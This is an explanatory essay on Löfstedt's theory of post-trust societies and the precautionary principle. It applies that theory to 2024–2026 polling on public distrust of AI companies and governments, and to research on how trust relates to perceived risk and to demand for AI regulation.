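# Löfstedt's post-trust society and public distrust of AI regulation

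## Löfstedt's argument about lost trust and precaution

A post-trust society is one in which the public has lost much of its confidence in governments and companies to handle risks to health, food and the environment. Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, coined the term. He is a Swede from Uppsala. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2021), he studied geography in the United States and wrote a doctorate on Swedish energy policy.

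In the article *Risk Communication and Management in the Twenty-First Century* (2004), Löfstedt argued that European regulators had lost the public's trust because of scandals. He said that a distrustful public sees more danger, and that regulators had responded by becoming more cautious. His book *Risk Management in Post-Trust Societies* (2005) uses case studies to examine how risk managers should deal with this distrust. His examples come from food, chemicals, waste, dams and nuclear power, not artificial intelligence. AI regulators may still face the situation he described, where many people trust neither the companies that build a technology nor the officials who oversee them.

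### Two models of regulation

Löfstedt divides European regulation into an old model, which he calls consensual, and a newer one, which he calls participatory-transparent.

Under the consensual model, officials and industry settled the rules in private, with trade union representatives helping to represent everyone else. Löfstedt dates the model in Britain to the Factory Laws of 1842 and finds versions of it in Sweden, Germany and France. The model was flexible. The chiefs of Britain's Alkali Inspectorate, which policed air pollution from chemical works, set broad national policy and left field inspectors to adapt it to each site. Industry liked this approach, and in 1949 a chemical industry journal called the inspectors "a remarkable body of men". Academics liked it too, and as late as the 1980s some compared Europe's career officials favourably with the inexperienced staff and constantly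 changing heads of American agencies.

The public seems to have accepted close collaboration between industry and its regulator. In a 1979 survey, only 4% of British respondents thought it was improper. People seldom took part in policymaking, and nobody expected them to. Regulators made decisions and then informed the public. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth tried to be heard but mostly failed.

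The participatory-transparent model developed piecemeal, and by 2004 it had gone further in Britain than in Sweden. Regulators now publish their drafts, answer for what they propose, and invite citizens and interest groups to take part through panels, juries or round tables. Regulators also give more weight to environmental and social values and apply precaution more often. They try to separate risk assessment (the scientific estimate of how dangerous something is) from risk management (the decision about what to do about it), although Löfstedt notes that the US National Research Council recommended the opposite in 1996. Scientists have lost their former standing in the process. Journalists question their findings, and many people regard scientists as just another interest group.

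### From scandal to precaution

Löfstedt's explanation for the change starts with scandals. British ministers kept assuring the public that people could not catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, after it had begun to cross between species. John Major, then prime minister, thought it the country's worst crisis since Suez in 1956. In Belgium, in the summer of 1999, dioxin entered the food supply through contaminated fat in animal feed. The government knew but did not promptly tell the public. Two cabinet ministers resigned and the ruling party was voted out. Both hazards were real, but Löfstedt stresses how officials talked about them, or failed to. He gives other reasons for the fall in trust, including 24-hour television, the internet and the centralisation of government, but ranks the number and size of the scandals above them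 all.

Löfstedt reports large falls in trust. Trust in British policymakers fell from 39% in 1974 to 22% in 1996, and in Swedish policymakers from 65% in 1968 to 30% in 1999. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, confidence in parliament dropped from 65% to 33% in Finland, from 51% to 29% in Germany and from 48% to 37% in Spain.

These numbers show that trust declined, but they are weaker evidence of why. The Swedish series begins in 1968, about two decades before the run of scandals that Löfstedt blames, and all the others end before the Belgian dioxin affair. The figures include only a first and a last value for each country, so they don't show when trust fell. The surveys also asked about parliaments and policymakers in general, and someone who distrusts parliament may still trust food inspectors. Vogel (2003), a political scientist who had earlier written with Löfstedt on European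 regulation, cited political developments as well as regulatory failures to explain Europe's new approach to risk. Scandals surely damaged the ministries at the centre of them, but it is much less clear whether they account for most of a thirty-year decline.

The next step in Löfstedt's argument concerns perceived risk, meaning how dangerous people judge something to be, whatever the measured danger. Drawing on his own research and that of the psychologist Paul Slovic, he calls trust one of the most important variables in explaining it. In his account, people see less risk when they trust the regulator. This seems plausible, since a shopper, for example, cannot test a salmon for contaminants and has to take somebody's word for it. But the evidence Löfstedt cites is a correlation, and the causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear a technology have a reason to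 distrust whoever permits it. Other researchers, including Lennart Sjöberg, have challenged the finding, as Löfstedt acknowledges in his book.

His most vivid example is the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). In 1998 a small British study, since retracted, suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. The vast majority of medical experts disputed the link, but by the time Löfstedt was writing, about half the British public thought it might be real, and uptake had fallen from roughly 90% in 1998 to just over 80% in 2002.

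Löfstedt argues that regulators then choose precaution because they fear another scandal. This step connects public opinion to policy, and he gives it the least support. His article has no interviews with regulators about their motives and no count of precautionary rules before and after trust fell. He infers the motive from the timing and from a general sense of how officials behave under attack.

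Slovic had found that trust is much easier to destroy than to build. Löfstedt thought it highly unlikely that British regulators would regain the level of public trust they had before BSE, though he noted that the decline had tapered off.

### What Löfstedt objects to in precaution

The precautionary principle is, roughly, the rule that a threat to health or the environment can justify action before the science is settled. Löfstedt cites a study that found as many as nineteen formulations, which differ enough that two officials can invoke the principle and mean different things.

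Löfstedt accepts the precautionary principle on the terms that the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, set out in 2000. The Commission's guidelines placed the principle inside the existing framework of risk management, so a regulator who follows them still has to assess the danger and uses precaution as one more tool. He writes that Germany and Sweden had used the principle for thirty years with some degree of success. But he worries that it may become "a law unto itself", which officials cite when they would rather not do the assessment.

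Löfstedt uses groundnuts as his example. By his account, the Commission cited the precautionary principle when it banned groundnut imports from Africa, although scientific studies put the added risk from eating them at one liver cancer death per 100 million people. That would be about four deaths in the European Union of the time, which had a population of somewhat under 400 million. The case is a strong example of disproportionate regulation but weaker evidence for his larger argument, because he does not show that public distrust contributed to the decision.

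Löfstedt also thinks that misuse of precaution will itself make people distrust European regulators. In an endorsement of Löfstedt's book, the economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote that regulators can undermine trust by failing to act against a real risk, but can also damage their credibility by overreacting to a small one.

Löfstedt wants to repair the faults of the new model. He reports that many scientists and regulators would have welcomed a return to the consensual model, but he says the new one is "here to stay", precaution included, because distrust of the authorities is too high for anything else. Summing up his position as trust instead of precaution would therefore overstate it.

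### Doubts about participation and transparency

Most of those faults are in the parts of the new model that reformers were proudest of. In a later report, *The changing nature of communication and regulation of risk in Europe*, Löfstedt and his co-authors returned to the doubts of 2004. They asked whether regulators were ready for greater transparency, whether public deliberation actually increased trust in regulators, and whether decisions improved when scientists counted as just another interested party.

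The case for participation is that people who join a decision early feel that they own the result, and that people who see officials take note of their concerns are readier to accept a decision they dislike. Löfstedt grants both points, but his first objection concerns who takes part. In *The Role of Trust in the North Blackforest* (1999) he evaluated a project in south-western Germany that used citizen panels to help find sites for waste plants. The organisers invited a random sample of 5,440 people, of whom 198 accepted and 191 (3.5%) took part. Löfstedt observes that most people would rather go home after work and have a glass of wine. With so few acceptances, the volunteers in effect selected themselves and were not the cross-section of the public that random invitation is supposed to produce. They leaned left in a region that leaned Christian Democrat, and they had time to spare.

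Löfstedt suggests that officials who want to know what the silent majority thinks might do better with long face-to-face interviews. US researchers had developed a method for this, called mental models, in which they compare how experts and lay people understand a hazard and then write public information to close the gap. The method would reach people who would never join a panel, but it would give them no say in the decision, and so would not create the sense of ownership that was supposed to make participation work.

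Löfstedt's second difficulty is that the groups consulted may not want trust to grow. Sweden's chemicals inspectorate planned to ban certain antifouling paints, which keep marine life off a boat's hull, for pleasure boats. It consulted the boating associations, hoping to win their support. They attacked the science and warned that their members would defy a ban, perhaps by sailing to Estonia to buy more harmful paint. Löfstedt studied the boat owners themselves and found that they wanted to protect the sea and would happily comply. In his reading, the associations were trying to stop the ban by creating distrust in the process, and they failed. The case shows how badly representatives can misrepresent their members. It is weaker evidence against participation by ordinary citizens, since the boat owners themselves were on the regulator's side.

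Many of the scandals came about because officials made decisions in secret, and Löfstedt finds it hard to object to transparency in principle, but he worries about its effects. Under the consensual model, a regulator announced nothing until the parties had agreed. In an open process, everyone can see when the regulator is unsure, and if it is slow to respond, somebody else will explain the risk first. Löfstedt calls this gap a "policy vacuum", a term he takes from the risk scholars Douglas Powell and William Leiss. To fill it, an organisation needs public trust, a good communications operation and speed. In Britain, campaign groups increasingly had all three, while regulators and companies did not. He cites the disputes over genetically modified crops and over where to put nuclear waste as cases in which British regulators lost control of the agenda.

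Openness also makes scientific disagreement public. In April 2002 Swedish toxicologists reported, from rodent studies, that acrylamide was a possible human carcinogen. Epidemiologists publicly questioned the findings, and distrust of scientists rose. In the same period American scientists reported more PCBs, a family of industrial pollutants, in farmed Scottish salmon than in wild Alaskan fish. They judged the farmed fish unsafe by guidelines the US Environmental Protection Agency had written for recreational anglers. Other agencies, including Britain's food regulator, used different guidelines. Löfstedt asks whether anyone can expect shoppers, or even journalists, to compare several agencies' standards before buying fish.

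One objection, part of which Löfstedt raises himself, is that experts make mistakes, and these might last longer if experts worked only behind closed doors. Scientists wrongly ruled out any link between BSE and the human form of the disease. After the Chernobyl accident contaminated sheep in Cumbria, in the north of England, government experts prescribed procedures that ignored what local farmers knew, and the farmers turned out to be right. Löfstedt wonders whether the Cumbrian case is an exception and admits that this is difficult to answer.

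### Four strategies, four cases

The 2005 book compares four strategies for deciding about a risk, which Löfstedt traces to the sociologist Max Weber. A government can leave the matter to the ordinary political and legal process, including lawsuits. It can choose deliberation, in which citizens or interested groups discuss the decision with those who will make it. A technocratic strategy leaves the decision to scientific and technical experts, and an economic one bases it on whether a measure saves more than it costs. Real systems mix these strategies, and in *Risk Management in the United States* (2005), the book's American chapter, Löfstedt finds all four in use, with the White House budget office pressing for cost-benefit analysis, a scientific board advising the Environmental Protection Agency, and a 1990 law allowing an agency to negotiate a rule with the groups it will affect.

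In the book, Löfstedt counts the Black Forest panels as a success. *Germany and the Waste Incinerator in the North Black Forest* (2005) covers the siting of an incinerator and two aerobic digesters, which break down organic waste. The public deeply distrusted the proposers, and the press and local politicians were hostile to the panels, but the main parties eventually agreed on a site for the incinerator. The 3.5% response rate somewhat weakens the claim of success. Löfstedt's answer in 2004 was that the unrepresentative panels had reached a sensible outcome "to almost everyone's disbelief", which leaves open whether another such panel would do the same.

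The American case also began from distrust. International Paper needed new licences for four hydropower dams in Maine. It had a poor environmental and social record, according to *Risk and Public Perception*, a review of the book for the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group critical of health scares. The company chose to involve environmental groups in its decisions. In *Regulatory Negotiation* (2003), an earlier article on the case, Löfstedt found the process slow but without the usual adversarial fighting, and trust in the company rose. The ACSH reviewer adds that the process cost the company a great deal.

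In the remaining two cases experts decided, with opposite results. Barsebäck was a nuclear power station on the Swedish coast, across a narrow strait from Copenhagen. Experts regulated its safety without involving the public. According to the ACSH reviewer's account of the chapter, the outcome was acceptable only because Swedes trusted these experts from the outset. Yet Löfstedt's own figure for trust in Swedish policymakers by 1999 is 30%. Both can be true if Swedes had lost faith in politicians but still trusted nuclear inspectors, and in that case a national poll on trust in government is a poor guide to how much people trust a particular regulator.

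The historian Jan-Henrik Meyer interprets Barsebäck differently. *To trust or not to trust?* (2022) traces the tension between Denmark and Sweden over the plant until it closed in two stages, in 1999 and 2005, and concludes that "productive mistrust" was important for nuclear safety. If he is right, public trust makes an expert regulator's work easier but does not necessarily make the reactor safer.

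Brent Spar was a disused oil storage buoy that Shell proposed to sink at sea in 1995, with the backing of Britain's Department of Trade and Industry. Greenpeace activists occupied it, and people in Britain and abroad sided with Greenpeace. In *Risk Management in the UK* (2005), Löfstedt describes a technocratic strategy with almost no outside involvement and one-way communication, tried on a public that had little trust left after scandals over salmonella in eggs and mad cow disease. *The Brent Spar Controversy* (1997), an earlier article he wrote with the German sociologist Ortwin Renn, gave the campaigners and the press a larger role. It attributed the uproar to amplification by Greenpeace and the media, as well as to a government and a company that did not seem trustworthy. Löfstedt and Renn thought the sinking would probably have gone unnoticed without these factors.

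The book's advice relies most on comparing Barsebäck with Brent Spar, because the strategies were much the same but the levels of trust differed. The cases also differed in country, industry and opponent, and only Brent Spar had been occupied by campaigners in front of the cameras. Four cases that Löfstedt picked himself can make the role of trust plausible, but they cannot separate its effect from everything else that varied.

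### Matching the strategy to the distrust

In the last chapter, *Conclusions* (2005), Löfstedt draws three lessons from the cases and arranges the factors that mattered most into a decision tree for risk managers. The level of public trust is central to the choice of strategy, and the reason for distrust also matters. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, summarised the argument in an endorsement for the book. He wrote that different reasons for distrust require different responses, that technical competence can sometimes earn trust without public deliberation, and that deliberation can sometimes make distrust worse. The argument challenged the then-fashionable view that a regulator in trouble should start a dialogue.

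The advice assumes that a risk manager can find out why people distrust a particular body, which may be hard. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003) surveyed attitudes to government regulation of five risks and found that people mostly did not separate the qualities that might make a regulator trustworthy. Competence, care, fairness and openness formed one general dimension of trust, alongside a second dimension of scepticism about how officials make and carry out policy. The answers also looked surprisingly similar across the five risks. A regulator could learn from such a survey how much people distrust it, but would struggle to learn whether they think it incompetent or unfair, and the two problems need different remedies.

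## Public distrust of AI developers and of those who regulate them

Most Americans distrust the companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most doubt that their government can regulate them. People in many other countries have more confidence in their governments. Recent surveys are good evidence of whom the public distrusts and how much, but much poorer evidence of why. Löfstedt thought a risk manager had to know the reasons for distrust before choosing a strategy.

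### Distrust of AI developers

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults published on 30 September, found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the distrust may be a reaction to the news. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since Quinnipiac's AI poll in March.

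Distrust of AI developers and regulators has not stopped Americans from using AI. About half of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in the summer of 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In Löfstedt's vaccine example, by contrast, uptake fell as doubts spread.

The same people want outsiders to check the companies' work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% thought they should slow down. Together, 77% wanted a halt or a slowdown, though these are very different policies.

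Another national poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, had a similar result. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of 2,140 adults interviewed between 24 and 28 September thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast (76% against 54%). This is weaker evidence of distrust than Quinnipiac's result, since someone could trust a company's intentions and still think the industry is moving too quickly.

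Nearly three in four Americans said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). In October, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans about data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reported that 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what was in society's best interest, and 59% said the same of the national government.

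### Confidence in government to regulate AI

Unlike that comparison, a Pew survey found less confidence in the government than in the companies. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government (Pew Research Center, 2026).

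The two surveys need not conflict. The Californian researchers asked about society's interest for both companies and government, whereas Pew asked whether companies would be responsible and whether government would be effective. People could reasonably think companies are more selfish than the government but also more capable. The surveys don't show whether Americans distrust companies or the government more overall.

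Pew had asked the same two questions in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Donald Trump had replaced him by the second survey.

| Share with little or no confidence | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **In the US government to regulate AI** | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 54% | 74% |
| **In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | 59% | 59% |
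| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 59% | 65% |

Confidence in government changed little overall because a large rise among Republicans mostly offset a large fall among Democrats. Many respondents were probably rating the president as much as any regulator. The Next Web (2026) suggested instead that the public had noticed Washington's failure to produce a coherent framework for AI. That may have contributed, but it does not explain why Republicans became more confident.

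Neither party has broad public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said that neither could do a good job. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (Yam News, 2026) reported that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress.

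People in other countries are often more confident. In *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) compared 25 countries for Pew. A median of 55% of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 32% did not. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and it was about two-thirds or more in Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and several others. Pew's partners interviewed 28,333 people outside the United States between January and April 2025, and Pew ran two further surveys of Americans that spring, as IT-Online reported.

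Distrust of government on AI is far from universal, even in countries such as Germany, where Löfstedt reported falling confidence in parliament. Some of the difference may come from the wording of Pew's question, because "your country" sounds more appealing than a parliament or a ministry. Pew also found that supporters of the governing party were generally more trusting, so the American pattern is not unusual. In 19 countries, people more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. This matches the link between trust and perceived risk that Löfstedt relied on, though again either attitude could cause the other.

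### The British survey

In a late 2025 survey of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, 84% feared that the government would put technology companies first when regulating AI. The results came out a day after the technology minister effectively dismissed the idea of an overarching AI bill (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*).

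Published accounts word the finding in two ways. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an article by one of the Institute's associate directors, described 84% as concerned that ministers were "putting the needs of the technology sector ahead of the public". *Public support independent AI regulation*, a trade-press report of the survey in CIR Magazine, gave a stronger version, that 84% feared the government would prioritise its partnerships with large technology companies. The Institute's director, Gaia Marcus, used the stronger version in 2026, quoted in Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it’s AI’s biggest problem*. People can be concerned about favouritism without expecting it, and few would tell an interviewer that they were unconcerned. The Institute also campaigns for stricter AI law. But even after allowing generously for the wording, a majority would still suspect the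 government of favouring industry.

The British were less distrustful of the companies themselves than the Americans were. Parker reported that 51% of Britons did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. If both figures are roughly right, many people who would not call the companies untrustworthy still worry that the government is too close to them.

### Doubts about motives and doubts about competence

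Löfstedt held that different causes of distrust need different remedies. A regulator that people think is incompetent can hire better scientists and show good results. These steps will do little for a regulator that people think is biased, because they will suspect that its scientists are working for the wrong side. Löfstedt developed his advice from food, chemicals and energy, and none of these pollsters used it, so sorting opinions about AI by the cause of distrust is an extrapolation.

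Doubts about AI developers are mostly about their motives, since hardly anyone seems to doubt that these companies can build powerful AI. The Californian question was about society's best interest, and the British one was about the public interest. Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* describes a British discussion of health data in which one participant thought large companies did not have patients' best interests at heart. Marcus said that people do not trust private companies to "mark their own homework".

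Doubt about whether developers can control AI is separate from doubt about their motives. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone in the smaller group might think that developers mean well but still doubt their competence. Better safety engineering could reassure that person, but not someone who thinks the companies put profit first.

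Doubts about government are more mixed. The British worry about favouritism is a doubt about motives, as is the complaint that Washington does not take the risks seriously. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom the Associated Press interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), said of the president's approach that "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". She was objecting to a choice the government had made, so more expertise in Washington would not address her objection. Pew asked whether the government could regulate effectively. The swing between the parties suggests that many people answered according to whether they liked the administration, even though the question seems to be about competence.

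Participants in British deliberations doubted whether regulators had the "teeth" and the capacity to act against big technology companies, and one thought that penalties might be insignificant to firms of that size. Even an honest and expert regulator could lack this power if the law let it impose only small fines.

On balance, public distrust of both AI developers and governments seems to depend more on their motives than on their competence. That would fit with Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that Americans most trust independent experts from outside both government and the industry. The conclusion is tentative, partly because pollsters so often mention motives or competence in the question itself, and partly because Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents mostly did not separate a regulator's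 competence from its fairness or openness.

### How far AI resembles Löfstedt's cases

Public distrust of AI regulation most resembles Löfstedt's post-trust society in the suspicion that government and industry are too friendly. Hardly anyone in Britain objected to such closeness in 1979, though the 1979 and 2025 survey questions differ too much to measure the change. Still, a minister who settled AI rules privately with developers, as in the consensual model, could not count on the acceptance that the old inspectors had.

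The regulators Löfstedt describes had the public's trust and lost it, in his view through scandals, whereas surveys about AI show trust that started low and has not collapsed. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys by an AI policy research group, described "low to middling" trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and trust in governments that was often not high either. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, another review, found that people in the United States and Britain trusted neither companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively alone. Since August 2024, Pew has found that the share of people with low confidence in the US government has risen by five percentage points, while the share for companies has not changed overall. Löfstedt's figure for trust in Swedish policymakers fell by 35 points,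 though over three decades.

Differences in question wording explain most of the apparent drop in Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI. In 2025, 44% trusted their country to do so, according to Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*, an article on Pew's international study. In February 2026, only 25% had at least some confidence in their government to regulate AI, but the figure was already 29% in Pew's 2024 survey, which used the same question as in 2026. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives another American figure, 31%, which dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reported as the lowest of all the countries surveyed. That figure must come from a different study, since Greece scored 22% in Pew's international study.

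Two years of data cannot rule out an earlier fall in trust, and people may distrust AI developers and regulators because they already distrusted technology companies and government. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin note that the national government ranked last of 25 sectors in Gallup's 2025 ratings. The writer in Computing blames technology companies' record on social media, where they spent years denying harms. Scandals may therefore still contribute to distrust of AI, but indirectly. That would make Löfstedt's advice harder to follow, because a new AI agency would have no mistakes of its own to investigate and no earlier level of trust to recover.

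Many places have no such agency. Congress had passed no law regulating AI by October 2026, so Americans who rate "the government" on AI have no equivalent of a food inspectorate in mind. In a Harvard/Harris poll that month, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. They might trust such an agency more than they trust Washington, as Swedes apparently trusted Barsebäck's inspectors more than their politicians.

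The public Löfstedt described also looked mainly to one national authority, whereas a few companies supply AI to much of the world. A Greek who uses an American chatbot depends partly on American regulation, whatever the Greek government does. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% across the 25 countries trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The nearest parallel among Löfstedt's cases is again Barsebäck, where Danes depended on Swedish regulators.

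AI developers also know far more about their products than the state does. A food agency can buy a salmon and test it. An AI regulator can test a model that is already on sale, but it needs the developer's cooperation to learn how the model was trained or what an unreleased model can do. In autumn 2026, Trump said that several leading developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements included no consequences for companies that ignored them. When oversight relies on voluntary cooperation, people who distrust the developers have good reason to doubt the regulator's assurances too, even if its staff are honest and competent.

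## Whether distrust leads to precautionary AI rules

Americans who distrust AI developers are more likely than others to want AI slowed down or banned. Distrust of government has a weaker and less certain effect, and may reduce support for strict rules. This fits poorly with Löfstedt's explanation of precaution, which starts from distrust of regulators. He argues that people who distrust a regulator see more danger, and that the regulator becomes cautious for fear of another scandal. Surveys offer some evidence on how trust in AI's developers and regulators relates to perceived risk and demand for rules, but there is much less evidence on why governments pass those rules.

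### Trust and perceived risk

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought that Löfstedt and others gave trust too much weight in explaining perceived risk. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he argued that the standard account left out important reasons for rejecting a technology, such as the feeling that it tampers with nature. He added in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) that the research behind that account used a misleading method.

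In *Risk Policy* (2003), a doctoral thesis supervised by Sjöberg, Viklund tested the link in four countries, using surveys from around the tenth anniversary of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Respondents rated how dangerous they considered each of a long list of risks. They also answered 42 questions about their general trust in other people, politicians and companies, and said how far they trusted the authorities to protect people from each of 19 risks.

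| Correlation with perceived risk | Britain | Sweden | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trust | −0.45 | −0.33 | −0.23 | not asked |
| Trust in the authorities to protect people | −0.32 | −0.23 | none | −0.17 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that perceived risk fell in perfect step as trust rose, and 0 would mean no link. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in perceived risk that trust accounts for. For general trust, this is about 20% in Britain, 11% in Sweden and 5% in Spain. The link mostly runs in the direction Löfstedt described, but trust doesn't explain most of the variation in perceived risk.

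Other psychologists had objected that Sjöberg found weak links between trust and perceived risk because his questions about trust were too general. But in Viklund's data, the more specific question gave the weaker link. The answer format also matters, since Sjöberg found that the two shared 15% of their variation when people gave numerical ratings, but 30% when they agreed or disagreed with statements.

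Viklund's strongest result was in Britain, where trust in the authorities' competence after a nuclear accident accounted for 41% of the variation in how secure people thought nuclear power was. But the two questions were nearly the same, because expecting the authorities to handle an accident well is a large part of considering nuclear power secure. Much of the dispute over the size of trust's effect may therefore come from how closely researchers' questions overlap.

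The link between distrust and perceived risk is moderate for AI too. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a May to July 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Perceived risk correlated at −0.31 with trust in government as part of the AI system, −0.39 with trust in AI companies and −0.43 with trust in AI technology. Trust in government alone would account for about a tenth of the variation in perceived risk.

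None of these correlations shows that distrust causes fear. In *Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) used three datasets on British attitudes to genetically modified (GM) food to compare two explanations. The first is that people who trust the regulator see less risk and therefore accept the food. The second is that people start with a general feeling that GM food is good or bad, which shapes their answers about its risks, benefits and regulator. The results favoured the second explanation, and trust looked more like a sign of accepting GM food than a reason for it.

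It is not settled whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or the reverse. In 2000, the psychologist Michael Siegrist found that a model in which trust comes first also fitted attitudes to gene technology. Surveys taken at a single time are poorly suited to choosing between the two explanations. If Poortinga and Pidgeon's explanation also holds for AI, some people distrust AI regulators because they dislike AI, and a better regulator would do little to reassure them.

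### Distrust and the demand for regulation

People who see more danger may not want the government to do more about it. Viklund asked people in Sweden, Spain, France and Britain how much they wanted the authorities to reduce each risk. The French perceived much more risk than the Swedes, but demands were very similar in all four countries. Within Britain, the correlation between trust and these demands was only about 0.20, and within each of the other three countries there was almost no relationship. This is a serious problem for Löfstedt's argument, because a regulator under public pressure responds to what people demand and cannot observe how afraid they are.

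Economists have found a stronger link by comparing countries. Aghion, Algan and colleagues compared up to 57 countries in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), measuring distrust as the share of people who said one needs to be very careful in dealing with others. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps needed to open a business. After allowing for income, education and population, they found that countries with ten percentage points more distrust required about 15% more steps.

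Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model in which some people are "civic" and others are not. Anyone can start a business, but an uncivic owner harms everyone else, for example by polluting. Each business produces between 0 and 1 unit of output, with an average of half a unit. Suppose each uncivic owner did 2 units of harm. Without regulation, everyone would go into business, and if more than a quarter of the population were uncivic, the total harm would exceed the total output. People would then vote to restrict entry. Some of the officials enforcing the restriction would also be uncivic and take bribes. Voters know this but still prefer corrupt control to none, because it keeps out some of the harmful businesses.

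The model has two stable outcomes. In one, people expect others to behave well, raise civic-minded children and need little regulation. In the other, they expect bad behaviour and corruption, so being civic-minded brings no advantage, and distrust and heavy regulation sustain each other. Aghion and colleagues treat their evidence as consistent with distrust causing regulation, but not as proof of it.

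This could explain why many Americans want binding rules for AI from a government they distrust. In 2026 polls, two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI, but 86% wanted developers to meet independent safety standards. If both polls are right, at least half of Americans hold both views. The views can be consistent, because a person can distrust the developers more than the government.

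The comparison with AI has limits. The correlation does not hold among poor countries, and Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with rigid employment rules. Also, the number of steps needed to open a business measures bureaucracy rather than precaution, since a country can require a dozen permits without protecting anyone from an uncertain danger.

Bullock and colleagues tested the demand for precaution more directly. They asked Americans whether they supported campaigns and regulation to slow AI development, and whether they supported bans on sentient AI, AI smarter than humans, and data centers large enough to train it. Average support was about 4.8 out of 7 for slowing AI down and 4.7 for the bans.

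The table gives their results on support for slowing AI down. The first column has simple correlations. The other columns show how much support changes, in standard deviations, when trust or perceived risk rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same.

| | Simple correlation | Allowing for demographics and other kinds of trust | Also allowing for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
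| Trust in government, one question | −0.28 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Trust in government, three questions | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | – | 0.49 |

Distrust of AI companies is clearly associated with more demand for a slowdown. The association roughly halves after controlling for perceived risk. This could be because people who distrust the companies see more danger and therefore want more control, or because a general dislike of AI underlies the distrust, the perceived risk and the demand for a slowdown. The association between distrust of companies and support for bans is smaller, and it disappears after controlling for perceived risk.

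The results for trust in government are harder to interpret because they reverse when other kinds of trust are taken into account. People who distrust government are more likely to want AI slowed down, as Löfstedt would predict, but they usually distrust AI companies and AI technology as well. Among people with the same level of trust in the companies and the technology, those who trust government more want slightly more restriction.

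The larger effect, 0.23, comes from a measure with three questions, two of which are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The effect may mostly show that people support rules they think a government can enforce. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question that mentions trust, the effect shrank to 0.09, which is small.

Distrust of developers seems to raise demand for strict rules, while distrust of government seems to lower it a little if nothing else changes. In practice, other things probably would change. For example, a scandal that damaged trust in an AI regulator might also damage trust in the companies it had failed to control, which could raise demand for precaution overall. Bullock and colleagues note that their survey cannot establish causes, and it also predates most of the public's experience with AI.

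Swedish evidence on trust in government is similar but weaker. *Politiskt förtroende och reglering av AI*, a University of Gothenburg study of political trust and AI regulation, found that people with more political trust were more supportive of regulating AI. It found no such relationship when it measured trust as satisfaction with democracy. An experiment partly confirmed the link, but giving people emotionally charged information had no significant effect. The study acknowledges that its data were out of date and its samples unrepresentative.

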